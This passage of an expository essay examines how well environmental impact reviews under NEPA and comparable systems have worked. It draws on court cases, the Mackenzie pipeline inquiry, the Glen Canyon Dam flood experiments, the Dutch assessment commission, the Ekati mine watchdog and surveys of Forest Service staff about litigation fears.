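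In 1986 a committee of the National Research Council proposed that scientists test the predictions in impact statements as hypotheses. In *NEPA's Insatiable Optimism*, an affectionate tribute to the Act, Rodgers (2009) admitted that this "didn't happen dramatically". He was more encouraged by the comment procedure, which he regarded as a rough kind of peer review. But peer reviewers see a forecast before the result is known, so they can't check it against what happened.

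### How a poor forecast could still change a project

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, focusing more on who had influence there than on whether the forecasts came true. He argued that because the agencies had to write about subjects such as fish and archaeological sites, they hired specialists whose training and loyalties differed from those of the engineers and foresters. These specialists had little power on their own, because other people controlled the budgets and promotions, but outside groups gave them leverage. When a biologist warned that a chapter would not survive a challenge, an engineer who wanted to start on time had a reason to listen. The outside groups benefited too, because they could find the facts they needed to object in the specialists' work.

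If Taylor is right, the fear of lawsuits is why the bypass statement has forty pages on bats, and also why the biologist is invited to the meeting where the engineers choose the route. These effects are hard to separate, so a reform that removed the fear might shorten the statement but also exclude the biologist from that meeting.

Some projects did change. In the late 1980s the Corps proposed to widen and deepen the ship channel through Galveston Bay in Texas. Other agencies and local people objected to its statement, and the Corps then proposed a smaller channel and a plan to build marshes from the dredged mud. At about the same time, the Department of Energy was under pressure to choose a design for a new reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Cold War ended during the environmental review, the need for tritium shrank, and the department postponed the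 choice. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress "thank God for NEPA" in 1992.

Neither case depended on an accurate forecast. Objections changed the channel, and delay kept Watkins from buying the wrong reactor. A pointless delay of the same length would have helped him just as much, so his case is weak evidence that the analysis was good.

Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel, who reviewed power lines and similar projects for the state of Montana, doubted that analysis had ever had much influence on decisions. They cited the railroad surveys of 1853 to 1855, in which Jefferson Davis, then Secretary of War, compared possible routes to the Pacific and recommended the southernmost. Politicians eventually chose a different route, and the survey reports never mentioned the most important effect on wildlife, the near-extinction of the bison. Thompson and Wetzel thought many NEPA studies were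 little better, and that the real difference was that officials now had to decide in public.

### Changes that leave no trace

The effect the Act's drafters most hoped for is also the hardest to measure, because it occurs before an agency begins a statement. Suppose a highway department's engineers sketch ten bypasses in a year and drop four because their statements would need unfavorable chapters on wetlands. The other six remain unchanged after full statements. A researcher who compares the notices of intent with the records of decision will see only those six and conclude that the statements changed nothing, even though NEPA led the department to drop the other four.

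The researcher could also make the opposite mistake and give the Act too much credit. Wetlands are expensive to build on, and the engineers might have dropped two of the four anyway. Finding out would require knowing what the same engineers would have done without the Act, and no comparable group of federal engineers worked without it after 1970. Interviews help a little, but people questioned years later may remember themselves as more considerate than they were. Drafts and internal memos are better evidence where they survive, though engineers seldom write memos about options they rule out early.

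In 2009 Michael Gerrard, an environmental lawyer, published a short review of NEPA's effects outside the courtroom. Most of the Act's influence must occur there, because opponents take only a small share of reviews to court. Scholars can count court cases, but they have no record of the roads and other projects that nobody proposed because of the Act. Claims that NEPA prevents a great deal of damage, or almost none, therefore rest largely on judgment.

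### Methow Valley and the worst case

In the 1980s a company wanted to build a ski resort at Sandy Butte, in a national forest above the Methow Valley in Washington State. The valley had a large herd of migratory mule deer. The Forest Service estimated that development around the resort might reduce the herd by up to 15 per cent, while state game officials feared a loss of half. The Ninth Circuit found the Forest Service's environmental impact statement inadequate, partly because it lacked a complete plan for reducing the harm and a worst-case analysis.

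The Supreme Court reversed that judgment without dissent in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, decided on 1 May 1989. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it meant losing the entire herd. An agency must still discuss in reasonable detail how it might mitigate the harm, but NEPA does not require it to have a finished plan or to carry one out.

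How much this matters depends on whether agencies keep promises that NEPA does not enforce. In Culhane's sample they generally did. He rated 22 of the 35 mitigation forecasts he audited as close, a better record than for any other group of forecasts. But his evidence predates the ruling, and an agency can carry out a measure faithfully even if it does no good.

The other half of the case was about what an agency must do when it does not know enough. Under CEQ's 1978 regulations, an agency that lacked information essential to judging a serious harm, and still wanted to go ahead, had to describe the worst that could happen and estimate its probability. Courts held that an agency could not leave out a worst case just because it was improbable, and that the rule covered even environmental assessments, as Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee recounted in the Environment Canada volume. CEQ came to think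 that the rule encouraged speculation, and in 1986 replaced it with one that required agencies to analyse unlikely catastrophes only where credible scientific evidence supported them.

The Ninth Circuit ruled that agencies still had a duty to do worst-case analysis, because the duty came from earlier court decisions and not only from the regulation. Masterman (1989) argued that those decisions had never created such a duty. She also thought that requiring worst-case analysis would probably keep agencies from using other methods of evaluating risk, and that they would give the environment less weight in their decisions. In *Methow Valley* the Supreme Court also rejected the Ninth Circuit's view, holding that the duty had ended when CEQ withdrew the regulation.

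The old rule had some merit. People who cannot estimate the chance of an accident can often still describe it, and requiring them to do so makes an organisation write down what it would prefer not to think about, which is close to discovery. But an opponent can always imagine something worse than the worst case an agency describes and sue because it was left out, so the rule also encouraged defensive analysis.

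Real accidents complicate both arguments. Hunsaker and Lee looked for facilities where an accident had followed an environmental review and someone had monitored the results, and they found four. One was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated that a large break in the cooling system would expose people within 50 miles to a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 man-rem, the sum of their individual doses. The accident in March 1979 happened differently. Valves that should have been open were closed, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators switched off the emergency pumps. Later estimates of the dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 man-rem and averaged 1,900, so the Commission's figure was roughly right even though it was for a different accident.

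The Interior Department had expected a spill on land from the Alaska pipeline to kill plants and thaw the frozen ground. When more than 2,000 barrels escaped in July 1977, much of the damage came from the cleanup crews, who trampled the oil-soaked soil until its structure broke down. A compulsory worst-case chapter probably would not have predicted the trampling. Monitoring did find the damage, which is a reason to check a project's effects afterwards as well as forecast them.

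### Litigation-proof documents and a smarter NEPA

For NEPA's 25th anniversary, CEQ asked people with experience of the Act, including critics, how well it worked. In *A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years* (1997), CEQ called the Act a success. But Kathleen McGinty, who chaired CEQ, wrote in her opening letter that some agencies treated the statement as "an end in itself". She said this happens when an agency consults others only after it has effectively decided. Those consulted feel ignored and may oppose even a worthy project. The agency then tries to produce a "litigation-proof" document, which takes more time and money but is not necessarily better.

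The arithmetic in the bat chapter applies even to a manager with an open mind. McGinty described a problem that starts earlier, in agencies that had already made their decision and could use the analysis only to protect themselves. If she was right, earlier consultation would do more good than page limits. But the CEQ study gathered opinions and did not count how often this happened.

Most of the people CEQ consulted also wanted agencies to monitor projects after approval, to check the predictions and see whether mitigation worked. They thought this could also save money, because an agency that plans to monitor the results doesn't have to answer every question with certainty before the project starts. A few programmes already worked this way.

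Some critics called the Act weak, and others called it slow and expensive. Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, traced both complaints to its reliance on predictions without follow-up. He argued that because predictions are always inexact, opponents can always contest them, so agencies protect themselves by substituting quantity for quality and produce large, expensive documents that inform nobody.

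He also saw an accidental benefit in the burden of preparing a full impact statement. Lawyers call a rule a "penalty default" when it is unpleasant enough that people arrange their affairs to escape it. Agencies escape the full statement by promising enough mitigation to reach a finding of no significant impact. If the highway department lengthens its bridge at the outset to avoid the paperwork, the trout benefit even though the department never writes a full statement. This is one of the few early effects that leave a written record, because the promised measures appear in the environmental assessment. A reform that made full statements quick and cheap would therefore weaken the incentive to avoid harm.

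But NEPA does not require anyone to check whether the longer bridge spared the gravel, so the harm can turn out to be significant after all without the public or the agency knowing. Karkkainen wanted to make follow-up monitoring compulsory, to adjust the mitigation if the results were bad, and to have agencies manage environmental performance throughout a project's life. For the bypass, somebody would have to measure the noise on Mill Lane, and the department would have to build a barrier if it rose by more than the promised nine decibels. The engineers planning the next bypass could then start from a measured figure.

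Monitoring would give the department new decisions to defend, such as where to put the microphone that measures traffic noise. It also comes too late for some harms. A noise barrier can be built five years after the road opens, but by then the embankment will have covered the forty acres of wetland. Most of the people CEQ consulted favoured adjusting projects as they went along only where lasting damage was unlikely.

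## From 1974 on: environmental reviews that changed projects or produced new knowledge

Some environmental reviews have come closer to what Congress wanted in 1970 than the average impact statement, by changing a project or producing facts that its sponsor lacked and had little wish to find. Four stand out: a Canadian inquiry into an Arctic gas pipeline, a long research programme below Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, a Dutch commission that checks other people's impact reports, and a watchdog at a diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories. Only the Glen Canyon programme falls under NEPA.

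These four reviews are a biased sample. People who write about impact assessment cite them because they consider them successful, and nobody has compared any of them with a randomly chosen control group. At least two cost far more than an ordinary impact statement.

### The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry, 1974 to 1977

The nine-volume statement on the Alaska oil pipeline had not settled how the North Slope's natural gas would reach its buyers. In March 1974 Canadian Arctic Gas, a consortium of energy companies, applied to pipe it across the northern Yukon to the Mackenzie Delta and then south along the Mackenzie River to Alberta. The Canadian government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to examine how the pipeline would affect the North and recommend the terms on which companies might build it.

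Berger could write his own rules. According to the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry (1975), he first held hearings in four cities in April and May 1974, where organisations told him how they thought he should run the inquiry. Meanwhile, government experts under J. G. Fyles reviewed Arctic Gas's application and the studies the company had done for it. In July they sent the company a list of further information they wanted.

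Berger also persuaded the government to fund opposition to the pipeline. To qualify, a group had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard, show a record of concern for it, lack the funds to take part, and account for what it spent. Fourteen groups became full participants, according to the University of British Columbia's *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*. They attended all the meetings and testified, and their lawyers could question the company's engineers in public. In the United States at that time, an environmental group commenting on an impact statement could send a letter or, if it found a donor, sue.

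The inquiry held two sets of hearings. In Yellowknife, Berger heard specialists under cross-examination. He also went to all 35 cities, towns and villages in the Mackenzie Valley and the western Arctic, where people could speak in their own languages through interpreters. He took evidence from 300 experts and almost a thousand northerners (Berger 1977, *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*). Businessmen in Yellowknife told him they favoured the pipeline, while in one distant village virtually everybody opposed it.

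The hearings also brought out a problem with Arctic Gas's plan to chill the gas so that the buried pipe would not thaw the permafrost. Where the pipe crossed unfrozen ground, it would freeze the water in the soil, and the growing ice could lift the pipe and bend it. The company had testified that it could hold the pipe down, but late in the inquiry it disclosed that a fault in its test equipment had made the lifting force look smaller than it was. Its engineers might have found the fault anyway, but hostile experts were pressing them on exactly this subject at the time.

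Berger concluded that a pipeline down the Mackenzie Valley was feasible and need not do too much harm, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*. But he recommended waiting ten years so the government had time to settle Indigenous land claims. He opposed any pipeline across the northern Yukon because it would threaten the caribou and other wildlife that the Vuntut Gwich'in relied on.

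The government accepted the delay, and nobody has built the gas pipeline since. Berger was only partly responsible for this. The National Energy Board, which held its own hearings, also rejected Arctic Gas in 1977, and in later decades gas prices did as much as Berger to prevent construction. The ten-year delay also did not go as he had hoped. The government approved a smaller oil pipeline from Norman Wells, in the same valley, in 1981, and by 1987 only one of the region's Indigenous peoples, the Inuvialuit, had a final land settlement.

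The inquiry cost 5.3 million Canadian dollars and produced about 40,000 pages of evidence. The length did little harm, because ministers and the public could read Berger's report instead. No company built the pipeline, so nobody learned whether his forecasts about caribou were right. Later Canadian environmental assessments adopted many of his procedures, including funding for objectors and hearings in northern communities, according to IsumaTV's *The immediate and lasting impact of the inquiry*.

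### Glen Canyon Dam, from 1982

Around 1980 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs Glen Canyon Dam, planned to upgrade the dam's generators. It wrote an environmental assessment and found no significant impact. River guides, anglers and environmental groups were dissatisfied because they had watched the beaches of the Grand Canyon shrink as the Bureau raised and lowered the river to match demand for electricity. In December 1982 the Bureau began the Glen Canyon Environmental Studies to find out what its water releases were doing downstream.

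Scientists from several federal and state agencies did the work, and a committee of the National Research Council reviewed it. They found enough damage that the Secretary of the Interior ordered a full impact statement in 1989. In 1992 Congress required the Secretary to protect the canyon when operating the dam and to monitor the results over the long term. The statement, finished in 1995, compared nine ways of running the dam. It could draw on about twelve years of research, whereas most statements are written while the evidence is still being collected. The Department chose smaller daily swings in the river's level and provided for experimental floods.

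Before the dam, spring floods left sand along the banks. The reservoir now traps almost all the sand from upstream, and the canyon receives less than 5 per cent of its former supply. Tributaries below the dam still bring in some. The 1995 statement relied on the theory that this sand would build up on the riverbed over several years of gentle releases. An occasional flood could then lift it onto the banks, where it would rebuild beaches and shelter young fish. In March 1996 the Bureau tested this by releasing 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for a week.

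The beaches grew, but measurements in the following years showed that much of the new sand had come from the lower parts of existing sandbars. The river carried away most of the sand from the tributaries within weeks or months, rather than letting it build up on the bed for years. A flood long after the tributaries have delivered sand therefore depletes what the canyon has left. David Rubin and colleagues reported this in a 2002 article, *Recent sediment studies refute Glen Canyon Dam hypothesis*.

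This was a discovery in the strict sense. Experts had designed the policy in good faith on a theory that reviewers had accepted, and more careful drafting would not have exposed the error. A lawyer could not have found it by reading the statement, and a court would probably have upheld the analysis because it used the best knowledge of its day.

The scientists then changed the experiment. They wanted floods soon after a tributary, chiefly the Paria River, had delivered new sand. The Bureau released one in November 2004 and another, lasting 60 hours, in March 2008. For the second, the researchers set out to test several things at once, as the USGS's *2008 High-Flow Experiment at Glen Canyon Dam Benefits Colorado River Resources* (2010) explained: whether the water could rebuild sandbars, create habitat near the shore for the endangered humpback chub, and benefit archaeological sites and other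 resources. (The USGS, or U.S. Geological Survey, runs the canyon's research centre.)

*2008 High-flow experiment at Glen Canyon Dam* (2010) reports that backwaters, the quiet pools behind sandbars where young chub can shelter, covered 30 per cent more area across 116 places a month after the flood than a month before. The flood also helped young rainbow trout, an introduced species that competes with the chub and eats its young. So managers learned that building habitat for a rare fish does not necessarily increase its numbers.

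In 2012 the Interior Department adopted a standing rule under which enough new sand from the Paria would trigger a flood. Topping, Grams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*, compared the years that followed. (LTEMP is the dam's long-term experimental plan, which the Department adopted after a second impact statement in 2016.)

| Period | Times the sand supply triggered a flood | Floods released | Usual result for the sandbars |
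|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | 5 | 4 | Floods added more sand than normal releases removed |
| 2017 to 2025 | 5 | 2 | Normal releases removed more sand than floods added |

Individual floods mostly worked. Under the 2016 plan, sandbars grew at about 60 per cent of the measured sites during floods and shrank at only about 10 per cent. Between floods, ordinary releases wore the bars away again. The two periods are hard to compare because drought had lowered the reservoir in the second and other conditions changed too. But Topping and colleagues blamed the missing floods for the poor state of both knowledge and the beaches. They wrote that "learning has been hampered" and headed one diagram "Not following the experimental design".

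During each flood, the dam must send some of the water around its turbines, so that water generates no electricity. Grams, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River*, thought that managers might still reach their goals for sand in a prolonged drought, but probably only by substantially changing how they run the dam. Salter and Grams (2026), in *Modeled sand transport, sandbar volumes, and reservoir operations for the Colorado River*, predicted the amount of sand, the size of the sandbars and the frequency of floods from 2027 to 2060 under each proposed way of operating the dam. The research still informs decisions after more than forty years, which is very rare for an impact statement.

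### The Dutch commission, from 1987

The Berger inquiry and the Glen Canyon studies were each set up for one place, but the Dutch tried to make outside scrutiny routine. According to the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, the impact assessment system they designed around 1980 deliberately went beyond the European rules then under discussion, including by adding independent advice on what a study should cover.

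The Commission has existed by law since 1987. *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands* (Laeven, 2012) describes how its secretariat puts together a group of outside experts for each case. Before the study begins, the experts can recommend which effects and alternatives it should cover. After consultants have written the report, usually for the developer or the public authority behind the plan, the experts can check whether it contains the information needed for the decision. The Commission publishes its findings, but it cannot block the plan and takes no position on whether the authority should approve it.

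The first kind of advice can be simple. In 2025, when The Hague was working out how to heat each neighbourhood without natural gas, the Commission told the city to study cooling as well. If the city chose a heating-only system, residents would probably buy air conditioners during hot summers, straining the electricity grid. A consultant asked to compare heating systems had no reason to raise this. When the Commission raised it, the city could still choose a different system.

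In giving the second kind of advice in 2017, the experts found major shortcomings in 70 per cent of the reports they reviewed, according to the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*. The authorities sent back amended versions in half of those cases, and 80 per cent of the amended reports were complete. The gaps mainly concerned protected natural areas and greener alternatives, the subjects a developer would most want to leave out.

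Since then the results have become much worse. *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report the Commission publishes under its Dutch name, Commissie mer, shows that only 6 of 68 reports had all the essential information. Of 17 that authorities had supplemented after an earlier review, 3 were sufficient. The year before, 8 of 25 were, according to Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026).

Part of the decline may come from a change in what the experts review. A 2024 planning law requires municipalities and provinces to write broad "visions" for their whole territory, and 32 of the Commission's 155 advisory reports in 2025 dealt with these. Pieter Jongejans of the Commission said that the first visions were often too abstract for anyone to compare alternatives or assess concrete effects. The country has had expert reviewers for almost forty years, but many of these visions had the same problem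 as the American forecasts that were too vague to check.

It is harder to establish whether the reviews change decisions, because the Commission counts complete reports, not altered plans. Marianne Schuerhoff, who coordinated its largest review of 2025, praised the Ministry of Defence for really using an impact report to weigh where to put training grounds and ammunition stores. She has a stake in the reviews, but she also said that this works less well in some other national cases because of various sensitivities. The Government of the Netherlands' *Final Evaluation of the MFA-NL Supported Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA)* (2017) was also favourable, but it covered the Commission's advice to foreign governments.

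A better sign is that authorities keep asking the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment for advice when they don't have to. In 2024 they requested 101 of its 155 advisory reports voluntarily. They have had to pay for the advice since mid-2014, when the national government also made it compulsory less often. The number of advisory reports fell by about a quarter in the following year, according to the Commission's *Annual report 2015*.

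The Commission has also had no budget since 2023 to track impact reports nationally, as members of the Dutch Senate complained in a letter from its infrastructure committee (2025). At a committee meeting in September 2026, a senator said that municipalities were far behind in writing the assessments their new plans needed (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een mondeling overleg*, 2026). Deadlines proposed by the European Union may do more damage than the lack of budget or the backlog. The Commission warned that they would probably leave no time for its advice on scope (Commissie mer, *Position paper milieuomnibus*, 2026). It expected the deadlines to cause delays later, when judges annulled decisions based on hurried reports.

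The Commission's independence is also in dispute. In March 2025 the newspaper *Trouw* accused it of watering down a report under pressure from Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. The accusation may be unfair, but it shows a weakness of advisers without formal power, which have little influence left if people stop believing them. An agency that loses a lawsuit can still correct its analysis.

### The watchdog at the Ekati mine, from 1997

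Ekati, about 300 kilometres north-east of Yellowknife, was Canada's first diamond mine. A federal panel began assessing the project in December 1994. In June 1996 it advised the government to approve the mine, subject to 29 recommendations, several of them about monitoring. To make sure the recommendations were followed, the federal and territorial governments signed a binding agreement with the mining company, BHP. The agreement created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency in 1997.

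The agency does little monitoring itself. The company measures the water, fish, air and caribou, and regulators set the limits. The agency's directors, who include biologists and people with decades of experience of the mine, read the results, visit the site and publish a judgement on the company and each regulator. Ross (2003), in *The Independent Environmental Watchdog*, called the arrangement an experiment in follow-up. The company also had a contractual duty to compare Ekati's actual effects with the predicted ones every three years, a follow-up audit that NEPA never required.

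The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *A northern perspective of follow up in environmental assessment* (2017) reported no major environmental impacts during the period when BHP still ran the mine. By 2024, however, mercury was rising in lake trout downstream of the mine's waste water, and almost all the trout that the company sampled contained more mercury than the level at which people might need to limit how much they eat. Selenium was also building up in whitefish, which seemed to be producing fewer eggs.

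The mine may not have caused all of this, since trout in Kodiak Lake, which receives no waste water, also had high mercury. But the dispute over selenium shows how an outsider can change the question. Burgundy Diamond Mines, which owned Ekati by then, thought high levels in whitefish livers were no cause for concern because Indigenous people don't eat the livers. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency was worried about the fish. In its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), it asked the company to test eggs and ovaries in 2026 instead of waiting for the next regular sampling in 2030. The test could have shown whether the whitefish were failing to reproduce, which the company had no commercial reason to find out.

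The agency won some smaller victories. It asked the territorial government to inspect the mine more often, and the number of inspections rose, though not yet to its pre-pandemic level. It called the company's plan for contaminated seepage vague and incomplete, and the regional Land and Water Board ordered a better one. In July 2025 it objected that the company's public summary left out breaches of the water licence and gave too little detail on mercury and selenium (Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, *Comments on the 2024 Environmental Agreement Annual Report, Ekati Diamond Mine*, 2025). The company submitted a revised report in October.

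The agency could not make anyone act on the larger findings. The federal fisheries department, which has the expertise on fish, offered no meaningful comment on the 2024 results, and the agency called that silence "disturbing". As far as the agency knew, neither the Board nor the inspectors had responded formally to a rising number of licence breaches. Burgundy's cameras for counting traffic on the haul roads worked on fewer than half the days on two of the three roads. The agency judged the three-yearly comparison with the original predictions unsatisfactory, with gaps on air, water, fish and caribou, according to the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *Environmental Impact Report 2025, Comments, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026).

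Burgundy then sought protection from its creditors in May 2026, and a court appointed a receiver in July after nobody bought the mine. The 1997 agreement requires the operator to pay for the watchdog, but Burgundy was insolvent and couldn't. The territorial government, now responsible for the clean-up, holds about 326 million Canadian dollars in security from the company. Niemuth (2026), in *Gov't consultations underway on shutdown of N.W.T.'s Ekati diamond mine watchdog*, reported that the watchdog's budget currently comes out of that sum.

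The two governments have therefore proposed to end the agreement, dissolve the agency and spend its share on the clean-up. In their letter, quoted in *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting down Ekati watchdog* (Blake, 2026), they asked whether this would use the money "more effectively". The agency's director, Marc Casas, replied that the site has ten open pits and no final closure plan, and that good advice prevents expensive mistakes. He also pointed out that under the agreement the agency "shall exist until full and final reclamation of the project site is completed". The governments had not yet decided in mid-November, when *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty* (Blake, 2026) covered what may have been the agency's last annual meeting.

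### Which arrangements mattered

These four cases cannot show which arrangements made the difference, because all four are successes. Funded objectors, for instance, may have taken part in just as many reviews that changed nothing, and nobody has counted those. The cases do suggest some features worth considering when drafting a duty to do research, whether on dams or on AI models, but they also provide evidence against each one.

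**Someone other than the proponent set the questions.** The Mackenzie inquiry is the best example, because government experts and funded opponents could ask about whatever Arctic Gas had left out. Glen Canyon is a partial exception. The Bureau of Reclamation commissioned the early studies of its own dam, and they still found damage, but it did so only after a public quarrel and with the National Research Council reviewing the work. Having an outsider set the questions also doesn't guarantee good answers. The Dutch Commission advised on the scope of 56 studies in 2025, yet nine out of ten finished reports that it reviewed that year lacked something essential.

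Funding for reviewers seems just as important, and the Mackenzie inquiry is again the clearest evidence. Its funding let groups with no money of their own hire people who could argue with a pipeline engineer. The money can come from the organisation under review. BHP and its successors paid for the Ekati agency for almost thirty years, and the agency kept criticising them. The agreement prevented the company from cutting off the agency's funding because it disliked the criticism, and that protection probably mattered more than the source of the money. The protection failed when the company went bankrupt, which is also when monitoring a mine matters most. A fund that the company had to fill at the start would have avoided this.

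The Dutch fees are a partial test of whether payment makes a reviewer lenient. If authorities were buying favourable reviews, the share of reports judged complete should have risen after 2014, but it has fallen steeply. This suggests that the fees haven't made the Commission lenient, though it isn't conclusive, because the reports may have become worse or harder to write.

**Monitoring tested the predictions.** Glen Canyon most strongly supports Karkkainen's case for follow-up, because the scientists could only learn where the sand went by releasing a flood and measuring it. They then changed the timing of later floods. The Mackenzie inquiry counts against the claim that monitoring is essential, since Berger changed the fate of a huge project with forecasts that nobody checked. When the decision is whether to build at all, a plausible warning may have to be enough. Ekati shows that monitoring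 alone is not enough. The company measured selenium in the same lakes for years, and regulators received the warnings but did not respond.

The last feature is a decision that was still open when the results came in. Berger reported before the government had approved the pipeline, so ministers could accept the delay he recommended without tearing anything down. Glen Canyon Dam has stood since 1963, but the Interior Department decides every year how much water to release from it, and research could influence those decisions. An open decision does not guarantee that managers will act on the research, however. Between 2017 and 2025 the dam's managers had a rule, a supply of sand and good evidence that floods build beaches, but they released no flood on three of five occasions.

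The governments had approved the Ekati mine before the watchdog agency existed, and the agency's directors could only influence smaller decisions, such as how often inspectors came. The biggest remaining decision is how to close the site, including what to do with pits and rock piles that will stay on the land permanently. The agency has almost thirty years of observations that could inform the closure plan, but it may not be there when the territorial government writes it.

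## 2002 to 2020: what Forest Service staff said they were writing for

Unlike the Mackenzie inquiry, most environmental reviews are part of the ordinary work of agency employees. The US Forest Service, which manages 193 million acres of national forest and grassland, writes more of them than any other federal agency. Some researchers have surveyed and interviewed its staff about what they were trying to achieve, and others have counted its decisions and the lawsuits challenging those decisions. With both kinds of evidence, we can test whether fear of lawsuits shapes the reviews.

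A team of specialists, such as a wildlife biologist, a hydrologist and an archaeologist, analyses a Forest Service proposal and writes the review. A "line officer", who is usually a district ranger or forest supervisor and not part of the team, then decides what to do.

### The agency blames procedure

In 2001 Dale Bosworth, the new chief of the Forest Service, asked a team of employees whether procedure was keeping the agency from its work. They answered yes in *The Process Predicament* (USDA Forest Service, 2002). One of their examples began with a storm that blew down trees across almost 35,000 acres of a California forest in December 1995. By the summer of 1999 the staff had worked through several rounds of analysis and cleared 1,600 acres, and in September a fire burned through the rest.

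The team put planning and assessment at 40 per cent of the direct work in the national forests, or more than 250 million dollars a year, and thought better procedures could save up to 100 million of that. Both figures are weak because they rest on what the team called "educated guesses" by the agency's own people. The National Academy of Public Administration got the 40 per cent by interviewing Forest Service personnel, and the 100 million was an internal estimate that Congress's audit office had quoted. A later study by consultants put the cost of the agency's NEPA work in 2006 at 365 million dollars for nearly 6,000 reviews, or about 61,000 dollars each.

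After the fires of 2000, employees of the Bitterroot National Forest in Montana spent about 15,000 working days planning a recovery project. They had to assess its effects on 12 sensitive vertebrates and 27 sensitive plants, although they knew little about how most of these populations behaved. The line officer wrote that uncertainty about what judges would accept had led to extra analysis "for the courts" that was of little or no use to the public or officials. Opponents sued, and the settlement left part of the analysis unused. In North Carolina, a plan to cut or thin trees on 20 acres led to a 65-page environmental assessment and 81 pages of specialists' reports.

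The government's lawyers encouraged this thoroughness. At training sessions, they told employees that a court would treat work as not done if they had not written it down or could not find it quickly.

But an agency has an interest in blaming procedure for its failures. Line officers wrote the case histories about their own delayed projects, and the team used them to identify problems, not to find out how typical the problems were. Supporters of change also put the report to political use, entering it into the record of the U.S. House's *Oversight Hearing on Process Gridlock on the National Forests* (2002) in the month it came out. In *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020) noted that people who want more logging and mining are especially concerned about NEPA's costs, because the Act helped turn the agency away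 from both. They also doubted that anyone could isolate those costs, since a competent forester would survey for rare plants before a timber sale even without NEPA.

Bosworth's team admitted some facts that weakened its case. Managers in the Californian forest had lost nearly a year through their own choice of legal strategy. The agency's workforce had shrunk by 23 per cent between 1992 and 2000. A ranger district might write a 300-page study of a watershed when it needed a 15-page overview, because staff had misunderstood the requirement. Environmental lawyers used similar evidence in the *NEPA Study, Western Environmental Law Center Letter* (2020) to blame delays on staffing, training and falling budgets, not on the law. They also had an interest, since NEPA lawsuits are part of their work.

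### Choosing the longer review

The most direct evidence that staff write with opponents in mind comes from Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental and social risks*. They combined interviews, a survey and an analysis of court decisions. The survey asked 106 leaders of Forest Service teams why they had chosen a full impact statement over an environmental assessment, a choice that is supposed to depend on how significant the effects would be. David Seesholtz, one of the researchers, listed the share of leaders who put each reason among their top three for choosing the full statement in a summary that appears in *NEPA for the 21st Century Papers*:

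| Reason for writing a full impact statement | Share naming it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Degree of public interest or controversy | 72% |
| Likelihood of litigation and appeals | 49% |
| Likely environmental impacts | 31% |

So more than two-thirds of the leaders could give three reasons and did not include the one in the law. The 72 per cent is harder to interpret, because people often object to a project when they expect it to do harm. Some opponents also argue that a scientific dispute about the effects is a legal reason to write a full statement. The 49 per cent is better evidence of fear. The respondents may not be typical of the agency, though. *Visions of success and achievement in recreation-related USDA Forest Service NEPA processes* describes a survey of 106 team leaders who worked on recreation and travel. If these were the same people, as the matching number suggests, the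 results leave out logging, the activity that opponents challenge most often.

In the winter of 2006 to 2007 the researchers also interviewed 25 officials from the Forest Service and three other agencies. One said that government lawyers pushed for full statements because they were easier to defend. Another would start one straight away if there was "more than a 30% suspicion" that someone would stop a shorter review or threaten to sue. A third said that if he had to write a full statement anyway, he would "go for the gusto and have some significant impacts". Karkkainen had hoped that the burden of a full statement would push agencies towards gentler projects, but this official saw it as a reason to propose a bigger one.

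The longer document did not seem to help in court. In cases filed between 1989 and 2006, the Forest Service defended its assessments as successfully as its impact statements. Mortimer and colleagues concluded that the staff's choices might be misguided and were probably wasting time and money. But the comparison cannot settle whether they were right. If teams write full statements for the projects with the most determined opponents, those cases are harder to win, and an equal success rate could mean that the full statements do help. A fair test would compare similar projects with similar opponents.

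Smaller studies had similar findings to the survey. Martin (2012), in *Risk Management in United States Forest Service*, examined 21 NEPA documents and five cases and found that staff put most of their effort into managing the risk of opposition, appeals and lawsuits, and less into managing threats to the forest. The twelve district rangers in *Factors Influencing Line Officers' Decisions About National Environmental Policy Act Project Design* often regarded NEPA as a risk they had to manage.

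### What staff called success

A much larger survey seems at first to contradict all this. In May 2008 Stern, Predmore and colleagues (2010), in *The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act*, invited 6,277 Forest Service employees who worked on NEPA to take part, and 3,321 did. The employees rated 18 possible measures of a successful review from 1 (not important) to 7 (critical). Five of the measures show how the people who signed decisions differed from the specialists who did most of the analysis:

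| Measure of success | Overall rank | Line officers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of environmental analyses | 1 | 6.27 | 6.05 |
| The project goes ahead | 3 | 6.16 | 5.69 |
| The decision minimises environmental harm | 8 | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| The document is easy to read | 9 | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| No litigation or appeals | 18 | 3.58 | 4.16 |

Avoiding challenges came last, but the researchers had asked how NEPA reviews should work, not how they did. A biologist can think avoiding lawsuits is a poor goal and still spend a month on it. An employee who expects a lawsuit regardless may also aim to win it rather than avoid it, and so would give "no litigation" a low score. Staff disagreed about litigation more than about anything else in the survey, and 17 per cent chose protection from it as one of the three main purposes of a review.

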